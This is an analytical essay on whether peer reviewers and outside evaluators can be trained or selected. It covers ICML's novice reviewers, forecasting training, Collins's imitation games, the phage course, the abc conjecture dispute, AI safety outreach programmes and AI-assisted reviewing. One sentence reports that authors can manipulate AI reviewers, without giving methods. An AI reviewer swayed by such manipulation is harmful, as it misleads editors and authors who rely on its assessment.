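The organisers of the machine learning conference ICML combined training with selection in 2020. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, recruited mostly students and recent graduates of five American universities. They gave 187 people one paper each to review as a test, and 134 handed in a review. The organisers read these reviews, as did the papers' authors, and invited the 52 people who wrote the best ones to review for the conference.

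Only 12% of the 52 met the conference's usual requirements for volunteers, which were at least two papers at leading conferences or journals and some experience of reviewing. During the conference, the 52 could ask a senior researcher questions and received examples of good practice. The organisers also asked them to correct common faults in their first drafts, such as criticising the authors instead of the paper. This support took about half as much work as one senior reviewer's job at the conference.

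| | Newcomers | Regular reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of review (1 to 3) | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Average length in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 |
| Took part in the discussion of a paper | 68% | 58% |
| Revised the review after the authors replied | 61% | 43% |
| Papers per reviewer | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Match between paper and reviewer's expertise (0 to 1) | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The senior reviewers who rated the reviews did not know which reviewers were newcomers. But the newcomers had an easier job, because they had fewer papers to review and those papers suited them better (see the last two rows of the table). They may also have tried harder because it was their first time. At NeurIPS in the same year, first-time reviewers also received higher ratings than experienced ones.

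The length of the newcomers' reviews may have helped their ratings too. Goldberg and colleagues nearly tripled the length of reviews by adding useless padding, and this raised their ratings by about 9% of the scale's range. The gap between newcomers and regular reviewers at ICML was also 9% of the range. The newcomers' reviews were only two thirds longer, and much of the extra text was presumably useful, so length probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

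It is impossible to say exactly how much of the gap came from selection and how much from mentoring, because all 52 newcomers had both. A rough calculation suggests that selection could explain all of it. The organisers chose the best 39% of 134 people, and on a bell curve the top 39% are on average about 0.99 standard deviations above the mean. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the gap of 0.18 points is about 0.35 standard deviations. If the applicants were on average as good as the regular reviewers, selection alone would produce this gap as long as the quality of the test reviews had a correlation of

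0.35 / 0.99 ≈ 0.35

with the quality of later ones. Nobody measured this correlation, but 0.35 is plausible. Since mentoring showed no clear benefit at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, selection probably did more of the work at ICML.

The organisers could not have picked the same people from their CVs. Of those who passed the test, 77% had publications and 37% had reviewed before, compared with 72% and 36% of everyone who took it. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) found that, among 306 reviewers, neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted who wrote better reviews. Earlier research at the *BMJ* did link long training in statistics and epidemiology to better reviewing, so qualifications may still help in choosing reviewers. Even so, a field that needs outside evaluators could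 learn more about them from a test review than from a CV.

### Why did training work for forecasters?

Training has a better record in forecasting. The Good Judgment Project was a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. It randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course on probability. The course taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over the four years.

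They measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who thinks an event is 90% likely. If it happens, the score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

and if it doesn't, the score is 1.62. Forecasters could see their own scores and those of the leaders in their group, so someone who was regularly overconfident had a chance to find out. A reviewer who praises a worthless paper may never learn of the mistake. This is the main reason to think that feedback explains why training worked better for forecasters.

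The explanation has some problems, though. The untrained forecasters saw their scores too, so feedback can't explain the difference between the groups unless it helped people apply what the course had taught them. It wasn't especially quick either, since questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. (Money is an unlikely explanation, because the project paid people for taking part, whether or not they were accurate.)

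Part of the contrast may come from measurement. Each forecaster answered dozens of questions with clear outcomes, so researchers could detect an improvement of a few percent. They would have been very unlikely to detect one that small from three reviews per person, scored by editors with different tastes. Cochrane's figures imply that reviewers who received the *BMJ* training found 20% more errors, so in percentage terms it doesn't look worse than the forecasting training. Errors found and Brier scores are too different to compare directly, but it isn't clear that reviewing is much harder to teach than forecasting.

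Selection also had a large effect in forecasting. After the first year, the project put its best 2% of forecasters into elite teams. In the middle two weeks of a question, these "superforecasters" had an average Brier score of 0.19 in the second year, compared with 0.28 for trained members of ordinary teams. Training people who worked alone only lowered their score from 0.39 to 0.36 over the same period. The superforecasters also had better teammates, so selection doesn't explain the whole difference.

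### What the trials leave out

Most trials of reviewer training measure how good a review looks to an editor. The *BMJ* trial used the Review Quality Instrument, an eight-question form that rates, among other things, how well the reviewer discussed a paper's importance and originality. A reviewer who thoughtfully explains why a paper matters could therefore score well even if the paper turns out not to matter.

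These ratings contain some information. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which editors tended to give higher ratings to reviews that found more of the flaws planted in a manuscript. But ratings also depend on who gives them. At NeurIPS, authors rated reviews of their own papers 1.4 points lower, on a seven-point scale, when the reviews recommended rejection than when they recommended acceptance.

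Counting the planted errors a reviewer finds is more objective than scoring the quality of the review. In the *BMJ* trial, the reliability of the raters' error counts was 0.91, compared with 0.65 for their quality scores. But researchers can plant an error only if they already know the right answer. Biased randomisation, for example, is a mistake regardless of a reviewer's other views on medicine. This method can't test whether reviewers recognise an unimportant problem in AI safety, because researchers disagree about which problems are important.

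Agreement between reviewers is no better as a test. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed a training video to professors of public health and reported that these professors agreed more and scored more accurately. Scoring accurately meant matching each description of a proposal to its score on the NIH scale. Funders might well want this, but a reviewer can learn to use a scale correctly without getting better at recognising good research.

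### A possible trial in AI safety

To find out whether training improves judgement in AI safety, researchers could use old papers whose claims others have since tested. They might collect 30 pairs of papers on similar subjects, choosing pairs in which later work confirmed one paper's main claim and contradicted the other's. For example, one defence against jailbreaks might have survived new attacks while another failed. A panel from different schools of thought would have to agree on which claims held up before the trial. The organisers would remove the authors' names and avoid famous papers, since participants might remember how those papers' claims turned out.

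The participants could be researchers from neighbouring fields, who would pick the paper in each pair that they thought had held up. Since they would have to pick one, they couldn't raise their scores by becoming harsher, as reviewers could have in the *BMJ* trial. Everyone would first judge a few practice pairs. The organisers would then train a random half of the participants. In both the trained and untrained groups, they would tell a random half the right answer after each pair. Comparing participants who were told the answers with those who weren't would show whether feedback matters. The practice scores would show how much the organisers could have gained by just selecting the best scorers, without training anyone.

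Suppose untrained people choose correctly 60% of the time and training raises this to 65%. With 30 pairs each, luck gives people's scores a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 30 = 0.008, and real differences in ability might add 0.0025. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

15.7 × (0.008 + 0.0025) / 0.05² ≈ 66

With only 10 pairs each, it would take about 166 people. Testing whether feedback makes the training more effective would take roughly four times as many, if the extra benefit were also five percentage points.

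How the study decides which papers were good matters more than how many people take part. If AI safety researchers both taught the course and judged the papers, participants could improve their scores just by learning their teachers' opinions. The judgments should therefore come from replications, new attacks or measurements of later models wherever possible. The most useful pairs of papers would be those in which researchers in the field initially preferred the paper that turned out to be worse. If trained participants did worse than untrained ones on these pairs, the course would have taught them the field's mistakes.

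Importance would need a separate measure, such as whether independent groups still use a result five years later, though they might use it because it is fashionable. The trial would have to exclude claims about systems nobody has built. A funder who wanted help judging those claims would be assuming that people who judge settled questions well also judge open ones well.

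## Have outreach programmes produced competent outside evaluators?

Outreach programmes have sometimes taught newcomers to judge a field's work, but the most clearly successful programme did so mostly by turning them into members of the field. AI safety programmes report how many people attended, changed their minds or changed jobs, but none of the main ones seems to have published a test of whether participants judge research better afterwards.

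Recruiting people into a field is different from helping people outside it to judge its work, although many programmes try to do both. Suppose ten economists take a three-month course on alignment. Four leave economics for jobs at safety organisations, and six go back to their departments. A funder that counts career changes will record four successes and six failures. But the four now depend on the field for their salaries, so only the six can be outside evaluators. Counting career changes also doesn't measure whether any of the ten learned to tell a good alignment paper from a bad one.

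### Judging a field without working in it

Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the dispute over Joseph Weber's gravitational-wave detectors, thinks outsiders can become competent judges. In 2002 he and Robert Evans introduced the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to discuss a specialty competently without practising it. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) traces the idea partly to Collins's fieldwork. From the mid-1990s he went to nearly every conference the gravitational-wave physicists held and talked physics with them over meals. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their equipment, but he thought he could make reasonable technical judgements. He points out that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects are often in a similar position.

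Collins tested this with an "imitation game". A physicist set seven questions about gravitational waves, which Collins and a second physicist answered. Nine researchers in the field then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the real physicist. Seven couldn't tell and two chose Collins, according to *Faking it for physicists* (2006). The physicist Orzel noted in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* (2006) that the questions were qualitative, so the test left out much of what physicists do.

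*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a more informative test with eight new questions. This time the respondents were Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Several groups then marked the 72 answers without seeing the names, giving each answer 1 to 4 points, so each respondent could score at most 32.

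| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

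The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as they rated their colleagues. More surprisingly, the astronomers barely beat the social scientists, and the astronomers who did best had read gravitational-wave papers while serving on peer review committees. This counts against Polanyi's theory that scientists in neighbouring fields can check one another. But a scientist who can't explain why a detector should be underground might still notice a bad statistical argument, which the test didn't cover.

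The marks show how hard it is for novices to recognise an expert. The two social scientists who didn't know the field gave every group between 17 and 20 points. Two physicists from another university gave the specialists 22 on average and everyone else, including Collins, 18. But the social scientists who knew Collins's work put the groups in roughly the same order as the specialists did. Perhaps it takes much less knowledge to recognise expertise than to have it, though two markers is a very small sample.

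The test came closest to measuring judgement when Collins marked the answers, and he clearly separated the specialists from the others. But he thought the physicists had wrongly explained the benefit of building a detector underground, when his own explanation was ten years out of date. He had been to only about one meeting a year since the early 2010s.

Collins had also lost track of whom to believe. In 1996 Weber published a paper linking his old signals to bursts of gamma rays, and when Collins asked physicists about it, he found that nobody else had read it. They no longer trusted Weber, although an outsider would have seen nothing wrong with the paper. When LIGO detected its first real signal in 2015, Collins saved emails from 45 scientists but knew only about 20 of them. He thinks that a few years earlier he would have known about 40 and could have judged how seriously to take each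 one.

A summer course could teach the technical material Collins had missed, but probably not this kind of knowledge about people. Someone who spends years acquiring it may also become less independent. Collins writes of the physicists that he "got to like them and like their project". His career didn't depend on their success, because he kept his job in sociology, but friendship can also bias an evaluator.

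### What a novice can use instead

Most people who rely on experts will never have Collins's knowledge. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree:

1. The arguments each expert gives, including how well they answer the other side's objections.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
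3. What people who can assess experts think of them, which includes degrees and other credentials.
4. Each expert's interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Goldman warned that the number of experts on each side can mislead. Suppose an expert gets yes-or-no questions right 70% of the time, and a novice starts out undecided. If three such experts reach the same answer independently, the chance that they are right is

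0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

If two of them repeat the first, it is still 0.70. A novice therefore needs to know how the experts formed their opinions, which is often harder to find out than the opinions themselves.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, because a novice can sometimes check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. For example, anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. This works for AI safety researchers who make predictions about the next model, but not yet for those whose claims are all about much later systems.

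### The phage course

Max Delbrück, a physicist who moved into biology, helped give a new field common standards by teaching people to do its experiments. He studied bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) because he hoped that something so simple would show how genes work. When he met the microbiologist Salvador Luria at the end of 1940, Luria thought they were probably the only two people studying bacteriophages for this reason, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993).

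In 1945 Delbrück organised a summer course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. National Academies Press' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* records that the course ran for 26 years in a row, that Delbrück was the main teacher for the first three, and that he meant it for physicists and biochemists as well as biologists. Early students included the physicists Leo Szilard, who had worked on the first nuclear reactor, and Seymour Benzer, who later mapped the inside of a gene.

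Delbrück had already made the field's results easier to compare. In 1944 he persuaded colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Before this agreement, later called the phage treaty, laboratories often used their own phages and bacteria. If two laboratories got different results, the cause could have been a mistake or a difference between the viruses.

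Students could learn the basic measurement quickly. To count the phages in a liquid, a researcher dilutes it, mixes a little with bacteria and spreads the mixture on a plate. The bacteria grow into a cloudy layer, but each phage and its offspring kill the bacteria around them and leave a clear spot. If the researcher dilutes the liquid a million times and 0.1 millilitres of the result leaves 150 spots, the original contained about

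150 × 10 × 1,000,000 = 1.5 billion phages per millilitre

The spots appear within a day. If a physicist and a biologist got different counts, they could both repeat the experiment without first agreeing on a theory of the gene. The course therefore taught outsiders a test they could also apply to their teachers' work.

These methods spread as people moved between laboratories. Elie Wollman of the Pasteur Institute in Paris joined Delbrück's group at the California Institute of Technology, and many of the American phage researchers later spent time in Paris, as the National Academies Press memoir describes. Johnston (2005), in *Celebrating 60 years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, credits the course with helping to shape molecular biology. Maloy, in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, emphasises the hands-on experience that the course and its successors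 gave generations of scientists.

Most of this praise comes from people in the field or connected to the laboratory, and nobody compared the students with similar scientists who didn't attend. Physicists were moving into biology after the war anyway, so some would have learned about phages without the course. The general picture is still convincing, because the subject had almost no researchers in 1940, and a decade later laboratories on two continents were using the same viruses and methods.

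The shared standards also had a drawback. All seven phages kill the bacteria they infect, but some other phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium for many generations. Delbrück doubted for years that this happened, but André Lwoff, who began working on it in Paris around 1949, showed that it did. Why Evolution Is True's *Happy birthday Max Delbrück* (2016) traces many of the good traditions in molecular biology laboratories, and some of the bad ones, to Delbrück.

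The phage course is better evidence that outreach recruits researchers than that it produces competent outside evaluators. Benzer, for example, left physics and became a biologist. Some students presumably went back to their old fields and could judge phage research from there, but nobody seems to have studied how well they judged it.

### Workshops on the abc conjecture

Mathematicians have spent years trying to explain Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture to one another, with much less success. The conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c that share no factors and satisfy a + b = c. Multiply together the different prime numbers that divide a, b or c, using each prime only once, and call the result the radical, r. For example, 3 + 125 = 128, where 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, so

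r = 2 × 3 × 5 = 30

Here c is much larger than r, which is unusual. The conjecture states that for any exponent k greater than 1, however close to 1, only finitely many examples have c larger than rᵏ.

In August 2012, Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers in which he claimed to prove the conjecture using a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). The papers ran to more than 500 pages and relied on a similar amount of his earlier work, which few people knew. He declined every invitation to lecture on the theory abroad.

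The University of Oxford hosted a five-day workshop on the proof in December 2015. Mochizuki answered questions by Skype, and two colleagues from his institute, Yuichiro Hoshi and Go Yamashita, presented much of the material. Scientific American's *Biggest Mystery in Mathematics in Limbo after Cryptic Meeting* (2015) reports that the high point was a lecture by Kiran Kedlaya, an American number theorist, who showed how a 2008 result of Mochizuki's connected the conjecture to topology. Many participants found the later lectures hard to absorb. Jakob Stix, a German number theorist, complained that whoever chose the topics didn't understand how the whole proof worked, and suspected that nobody did. Minhyong Kim, one of the organisers, partly blamed the difficulty on Japanese lecturers being less used to interruptions.

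In 2018 Stix and Peter Scholze went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki, and came back convinced that it had a serious gap. They objected to the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. A simplified version of the argument helps to show what is at stake. Mochizuki wants to limit the size, h, of a quantity connected to a, b and c. He argues that multiplying h by a large number N changes it by no more than a small error, E. This would give

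Nh ≤ h + E, and therefore h ≤ E / (N − 1)

which is the kind of limit he needs. But the two sides come from different copies of the number system, each with its own scale. Scholze and Stix argued that converting them all to one consistent scale brings the large factor back. The result is then roughly Nh ≤ Nh + E, which is true of any h and so proves nothing. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood and were objecting to an argument he hadn't made.

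In 2020, a journal published by Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Scientific American's *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published* (2020) reports that Mochizuki's side had made no fundamental change to the proof in response to the objection. Much of the mathematical community thought the objection had settled the matter in 2018, and the journal's acceptance seemed unlikely to change many minds. One mathematician asked how a single referee could be expected to succeed where the best people in the field had failed. The papers came out in March 2021. Fesenko, in *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes*, defends the choice of journal by saying that 90% of the world's experts in the relevant area are based in Japan. That is a fair point about competence, but it also means that most of the available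 referees came from a small community around Mochizuki.

Goldman's criteria would not have helped a novice much. Both sides had excellent track records, and Scholze won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in 2018. The journal's connection to Mochizuki was a reason for suspicion but not evidence of an error. Most experts doubted the proof, but many were relying on Scholze and Stix, so their agreement was weaker evidence than their number suggests. Joshi argues in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) that both sides are wrong. On this view, Mochizuki never properly showed that there are enough of the structures his proof needs, and Scholze and Stix noticed the problem but wrongly concluded that such structures can't exist.

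### What a year of explanation achieved

Another group, Project LANA at ZEN University in Japan, has tried to settle the dispute with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof once someone has translated it into code. The project began its main work in September 2024. Its core members include Hoshi, Kedlaya and two mathematicians who led the team that checked a difficult theorem of Scholze's in Lean. ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) describes more than a year of discussions and "bootcamps" in four countries. Hoshi, whose job was to explain the theory, admitted that many members still saw an insurmountable wall between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12.

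In July 2026 the project was still suspending judgement on the proof, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). Its interim report identifies the same step as unclear and leaves open whether the proof has a gap or the members don't understand it well enough. The members also disagree with part of the 2018 objection. In passages quoted in a reader's comment on Woit (2026), *Various and Sundry*, they accept that the comparison Scholze and Stix described would fail, but argue that Mochizuki intended a different one, though they can't prove that his version works. Peter Woit, the mathematical physicist who writes the blog, thinks this confirms that the published proof has a gap and that refereeing failed.

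In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) describes his own group's separate attempt to put the argument into Lean. He considers the logic simple and wants the code mainly to communicate it. In April the group was early in the first of five stages, which covers the disputed step. Neither group has a complete proof in Lean. The software can check a step only after someone has written it down precisely, and LANA's members have not found a way to do that for the disputed step.

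The abc conjecture may soon be settled without Mochizuki's theory. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved it with extensive help from the AI model Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that he has so far released only the statements of the results in Lean, with the proofs to follow. Less than three weeks earlier he had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another famous problem about numbers, and the teams behind Lean certified it the next day. A checked proof of the abc conjecture would show that the conjecture is true, but not that Mochizuki's argument for it works.

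The workshops didn't produce a judgement that mathematicians on both sides could trust. Poor teaching may not be to blame, because if the proof does have a gap, people were right not to accept it. LANA did better as training, because its members can now say exactly which step they don't follow and where they disagree with earlier critics. But this took skilled mathematicians more than a year, with help from one of the theory's leading experts. The phage students could see within a day whether a method worked, but the Oxford participants had to decide whether to spend years on the theory without such a check.

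### What AI safety programmes have measured

Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 about the future of AI and its risks. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, so outreach could still inform many of them.

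Five or six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. These are high figures for one conversation. But Gates asked only yes-or-no questions, didn't ask which way beliefs had changed, and had no comparison group. Gates was also the interviewer, so some people may have said yes to be polite. Few people had replied to the original invitation, and Gates says this biased the sample towards friendly people.

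None of the people who took new action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Gates found this strange, but it could easily be chance. Only 13 of the 97 had expressed such interest, and 15% of 82 is about 12 people. If interest made no difference, the chance that none of those 12 had expressed it would be about

(1 − 13/97)¹² ≈ 0.18

The result suggests that asking people whether they want to join the field is a poor way to tell whether outreach has influenced them, because someone might start to take safety papers seriously as a reviewer without wanting to write one.

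The nonprofit FAR.AI runs Alignment Workshops, where established machine learning researchers spend a day or two with people who already work on safety. They often take place just before a major conference, which makes it easy for academics to attend. FAR.AI's accounts mostly describe who attended and what they discussed. Attendance by senior researchers has some value because they review papers and hire people, but it doesn't show that they reviewed any differently afterwards. Someone could test this by inviting researchers at random, then comparing how they and similar researchers who weren't invited score the same safety papers.

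The PIBBSS fellowship is closer to Polanyi's idea of overlapping neighbourhoods. It pairs researchers from fields such as biology, physics and the social sciences with mentors in AI safety for about three months. A fellow who returned to ecology could become a useful outside evaluator, because they would know something about alignment and have colleagues who could judge how alignment papers use ecology. But the evidence that the programme works comes mainly from its own reports on what fellows produced, what they thought of the fellowship and where they went next. This evidence doesn't show whether a returning ecologist can spot a weak alignment paper.

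MATS trains alignment researchers and mainly aims to recruit. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security, but this figure has no comparison group. People apply to MATS because they already want such jobs, and the programme picks those most likely to succeed. The best comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 60% of them also ended up in the field, MATS would have raised the share by about 20 percentage points.

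The Unjournal comes closer to measuring judgement, though it mostly covers economics and other social sciences. It pays researchers to evaluate papers in public and doesn't publish the papers itself. Evaluators write a report and score the paper on several criteria, with a range for their uncertainty. They also predict how prestigious a journal will publish it. Anyone can later check these predictions, but a good record would show that an evaluator understands what journals accept. Journals often reject the work that later matters most.

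The Unjournal also invites trial evaluations from people it hasn't commissioned, and can offer paid work to those who do well. Like ICML's test for new reviewers, this lets people without an impressive CV show their ability. But it mostly selects good evaluators and doesn't show that practice makes them better. PIBBSS and MATS could test whether their training improves evaluators by comparing how well fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place judge old papers whose claims others have since tested.

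## Can AI systems do part of the vetting?

Papers are now arriving much faster than people can be trained to judge them, which takes months or years. AI has made papers easier to write without adding experts to read them. AI systems can already help by finding errors and making reviews more useful to authors, but there is little evidence that they can identify which research is important.

### Cheap papers and scarce readers

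The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 meeting in early November, up from about 800 for each of the previous two meetings. Its programme committee has 99 members, so if each paper had three readers, each member would read about 50 papers. Machine learning conferences are growing even faster. By STOC's count, submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 60,000 for 2027.

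Many of the new papers may well be correct. What worries the STOC committee is that AI tools can solve important open problems for people who don't understand those problems and couldn't answer questions about them at a conference. The committee adopted several new rules as experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and every submission is public. This discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers show papers to an AI model without breaching confidentiality.
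- An author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but they have to disclose substantive use.

The author has to appear in the video, and an AI can't give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and watching each one once would take the committee about 700 hours, but STOC allows reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The video seems a sensible way to find out whether an author understands a proof, but it doesn't show whether the proof is right or the result matters. Even with the cap, the committee received slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 submissions it thought likely, though there might have been many more without the cap.

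Some papers would fail a much simpler test, a search for blanks and placeholders. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who studies peer review, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that contained blanks or results labeled as placeholders in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (2026). One had a note that its values "must be replaced by measured results before submission". Shah cautions that these notes don't prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to mislead. Twenty papers out of 60,000 is very few, but a search like this finds only papers whose authors forgot to delete the note.

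### Finding errors

Researchers can test an AI reviewer the way the *BMJ* tested human reviewers, by planting errors in papers and counting how many it finds. Shah prefers this to comparing AI reviews with past human scores, which are subjective, or asking people to rate the reviews, because style can sway the raters. *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025) includes slides in which Shah describes an early experiment. Shah's team made three versions of a paper, each with a different major error, and gave them to GPT-4, then a leading model. GPT-4 found one error consistently, found another only sometimes and with steering, and missed the third.

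*FLAWS* (Shah, 2025) reports a larger test, in which language models inserted 713 errors into papers that had passed peer review. Each error undermined one of the paper's key claims. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, found 39.1% of the errors when allowed ten guesses per paper. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so current models probably do better.

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report higher figures for a system they built for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The system reads a paper in five stages, each looking for a different kind of flaw. It can run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. To test the system, they used a language model to plant 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference,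 and compared the full system with a single prompt asking for a review.

| Kind of planted flaw | Found with a single request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The system did worst on flaws in significance. The stage that looks for these flaws found 53% of them, but the final review left out some of those it had found.

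For comparison, trained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found about a third of the major errors, though those were different errors in medical papers. Models may also spot errors that another model planted more easily than mistakes that people make. In the AAAI test, a model decided whether each review had found the error.

These detection rates don't account for false alarms, which matter a lot when most papers are sound. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 papers contain a serious error. A system that catches 76% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound papers will flag 76 flawed papers and 90 sound ones, so more than half of the flagged papers will be sound. A clean report would still be useful, because only about 3% of the papers that pass would contain a serious error, compared with 10% of all papers. The false alarm rate in this example is assumed, and real systems could have a very different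 one.

Authors can easily check a reported error if it points to a particular line of a proof. Several conferences have given authors private access to Google's Paper Assistant Tool before they submit. In a survey at ICML, 35.4% of respondents with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took them over an hour to fix (ICLR, 2026). People the tool had helped may have been more likely to respond, but the authors themselves accepted that these gaps were real.

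Authors may also try to fool an AI reviewer. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) reports that a new system was good at finding planted contradictions, but confirms that AI reviewers remain vulnerable to manipulation. The evidence supports using AI to look for errors before people review a paper, as long as someone checks what it reports and nobody treats a clean report as proof that the paper has no errors.

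### Improving reviews

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report a randomised study of AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025. They divided the papers into three groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews were eligible for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a system based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks and questions that the paper already answered. The system then sent private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the model Llama. The system pointed out that the paper gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

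The system sent suggestions on 18,946 reviews, and reviewers revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

That 89% exaggerates the benefit. Thakkar and colleagues took the 100 reviews only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, which excludes those who ignored the feedback or found little use for it. Reviewers who revised after feedback also added 80 words on average, and Goldberg and colleagues had found that people rate longer reviews higher even when the extra text is useless. In a later talk, whose slides Khuong and colleagues include, Thakkar said that feedback had made reviews improve more often. This partly answers the objection about which reviewers were included, but not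 the one about length.

The feedback had no detectable effect on whether papers were accepted. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This isn't surprising, because Thakkar and colleagues designed the system only to help reviewers express criticisms they already had, without suggesting new ones.

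Changing the rules on reviewers' own use of AI also seems to have little effect. At ICML in 2026, organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that banned language models or to one that allowed limited use of them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports almost no difference in scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. But 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a later survey admitted using a model anyway, which could have hidden part of any effect.

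AAAI went further and gave every paper that reached full review an AI review. Biswas and colleagues generated all 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. Each was clearly labeled as AI-generated, gave no score, and appeared alongside at least two human reviews. The conference then invited authors and committee members to rate the AI and human reviews from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses.

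AI reviews did better on six of nine questions. Their largest lead was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They scored worse for dwelling on minor issues (by 0.38 points) and for making technical errors of their own (by 0.22). Nearly half of the committee members said the AI had found problems that a person would have had difficulty catching, and nearly half said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

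The survey is probably biased in favor of the AI reviews. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors tend to mark down reviews that recommend rejecting their papers, and the AI reviews made no recommendation. Committee members rated human and AI reviews more similarly, and their opinions are probably a better guide. Because every paper had an AI review, the pilot can't show whether the AI reviews improved decisions.

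Newer models have done better in a blind comparison. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared 134 reviews of 124 academic drafts by well-paid human experts with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same drafts. Another company's model and some former journal editors judged the reviews. Both the model and the editors preferred the AI reviews, which made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the human reviews.

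This is strong evidence that AI can give authors good advice, although King and Worthington didn't measure whether the papers improved. The service that commissioned the human reviews asked for help with revision, not a judgment on whether to publish. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts that AI can help improve papers but argues that an accountable editor must still decide what to publish.

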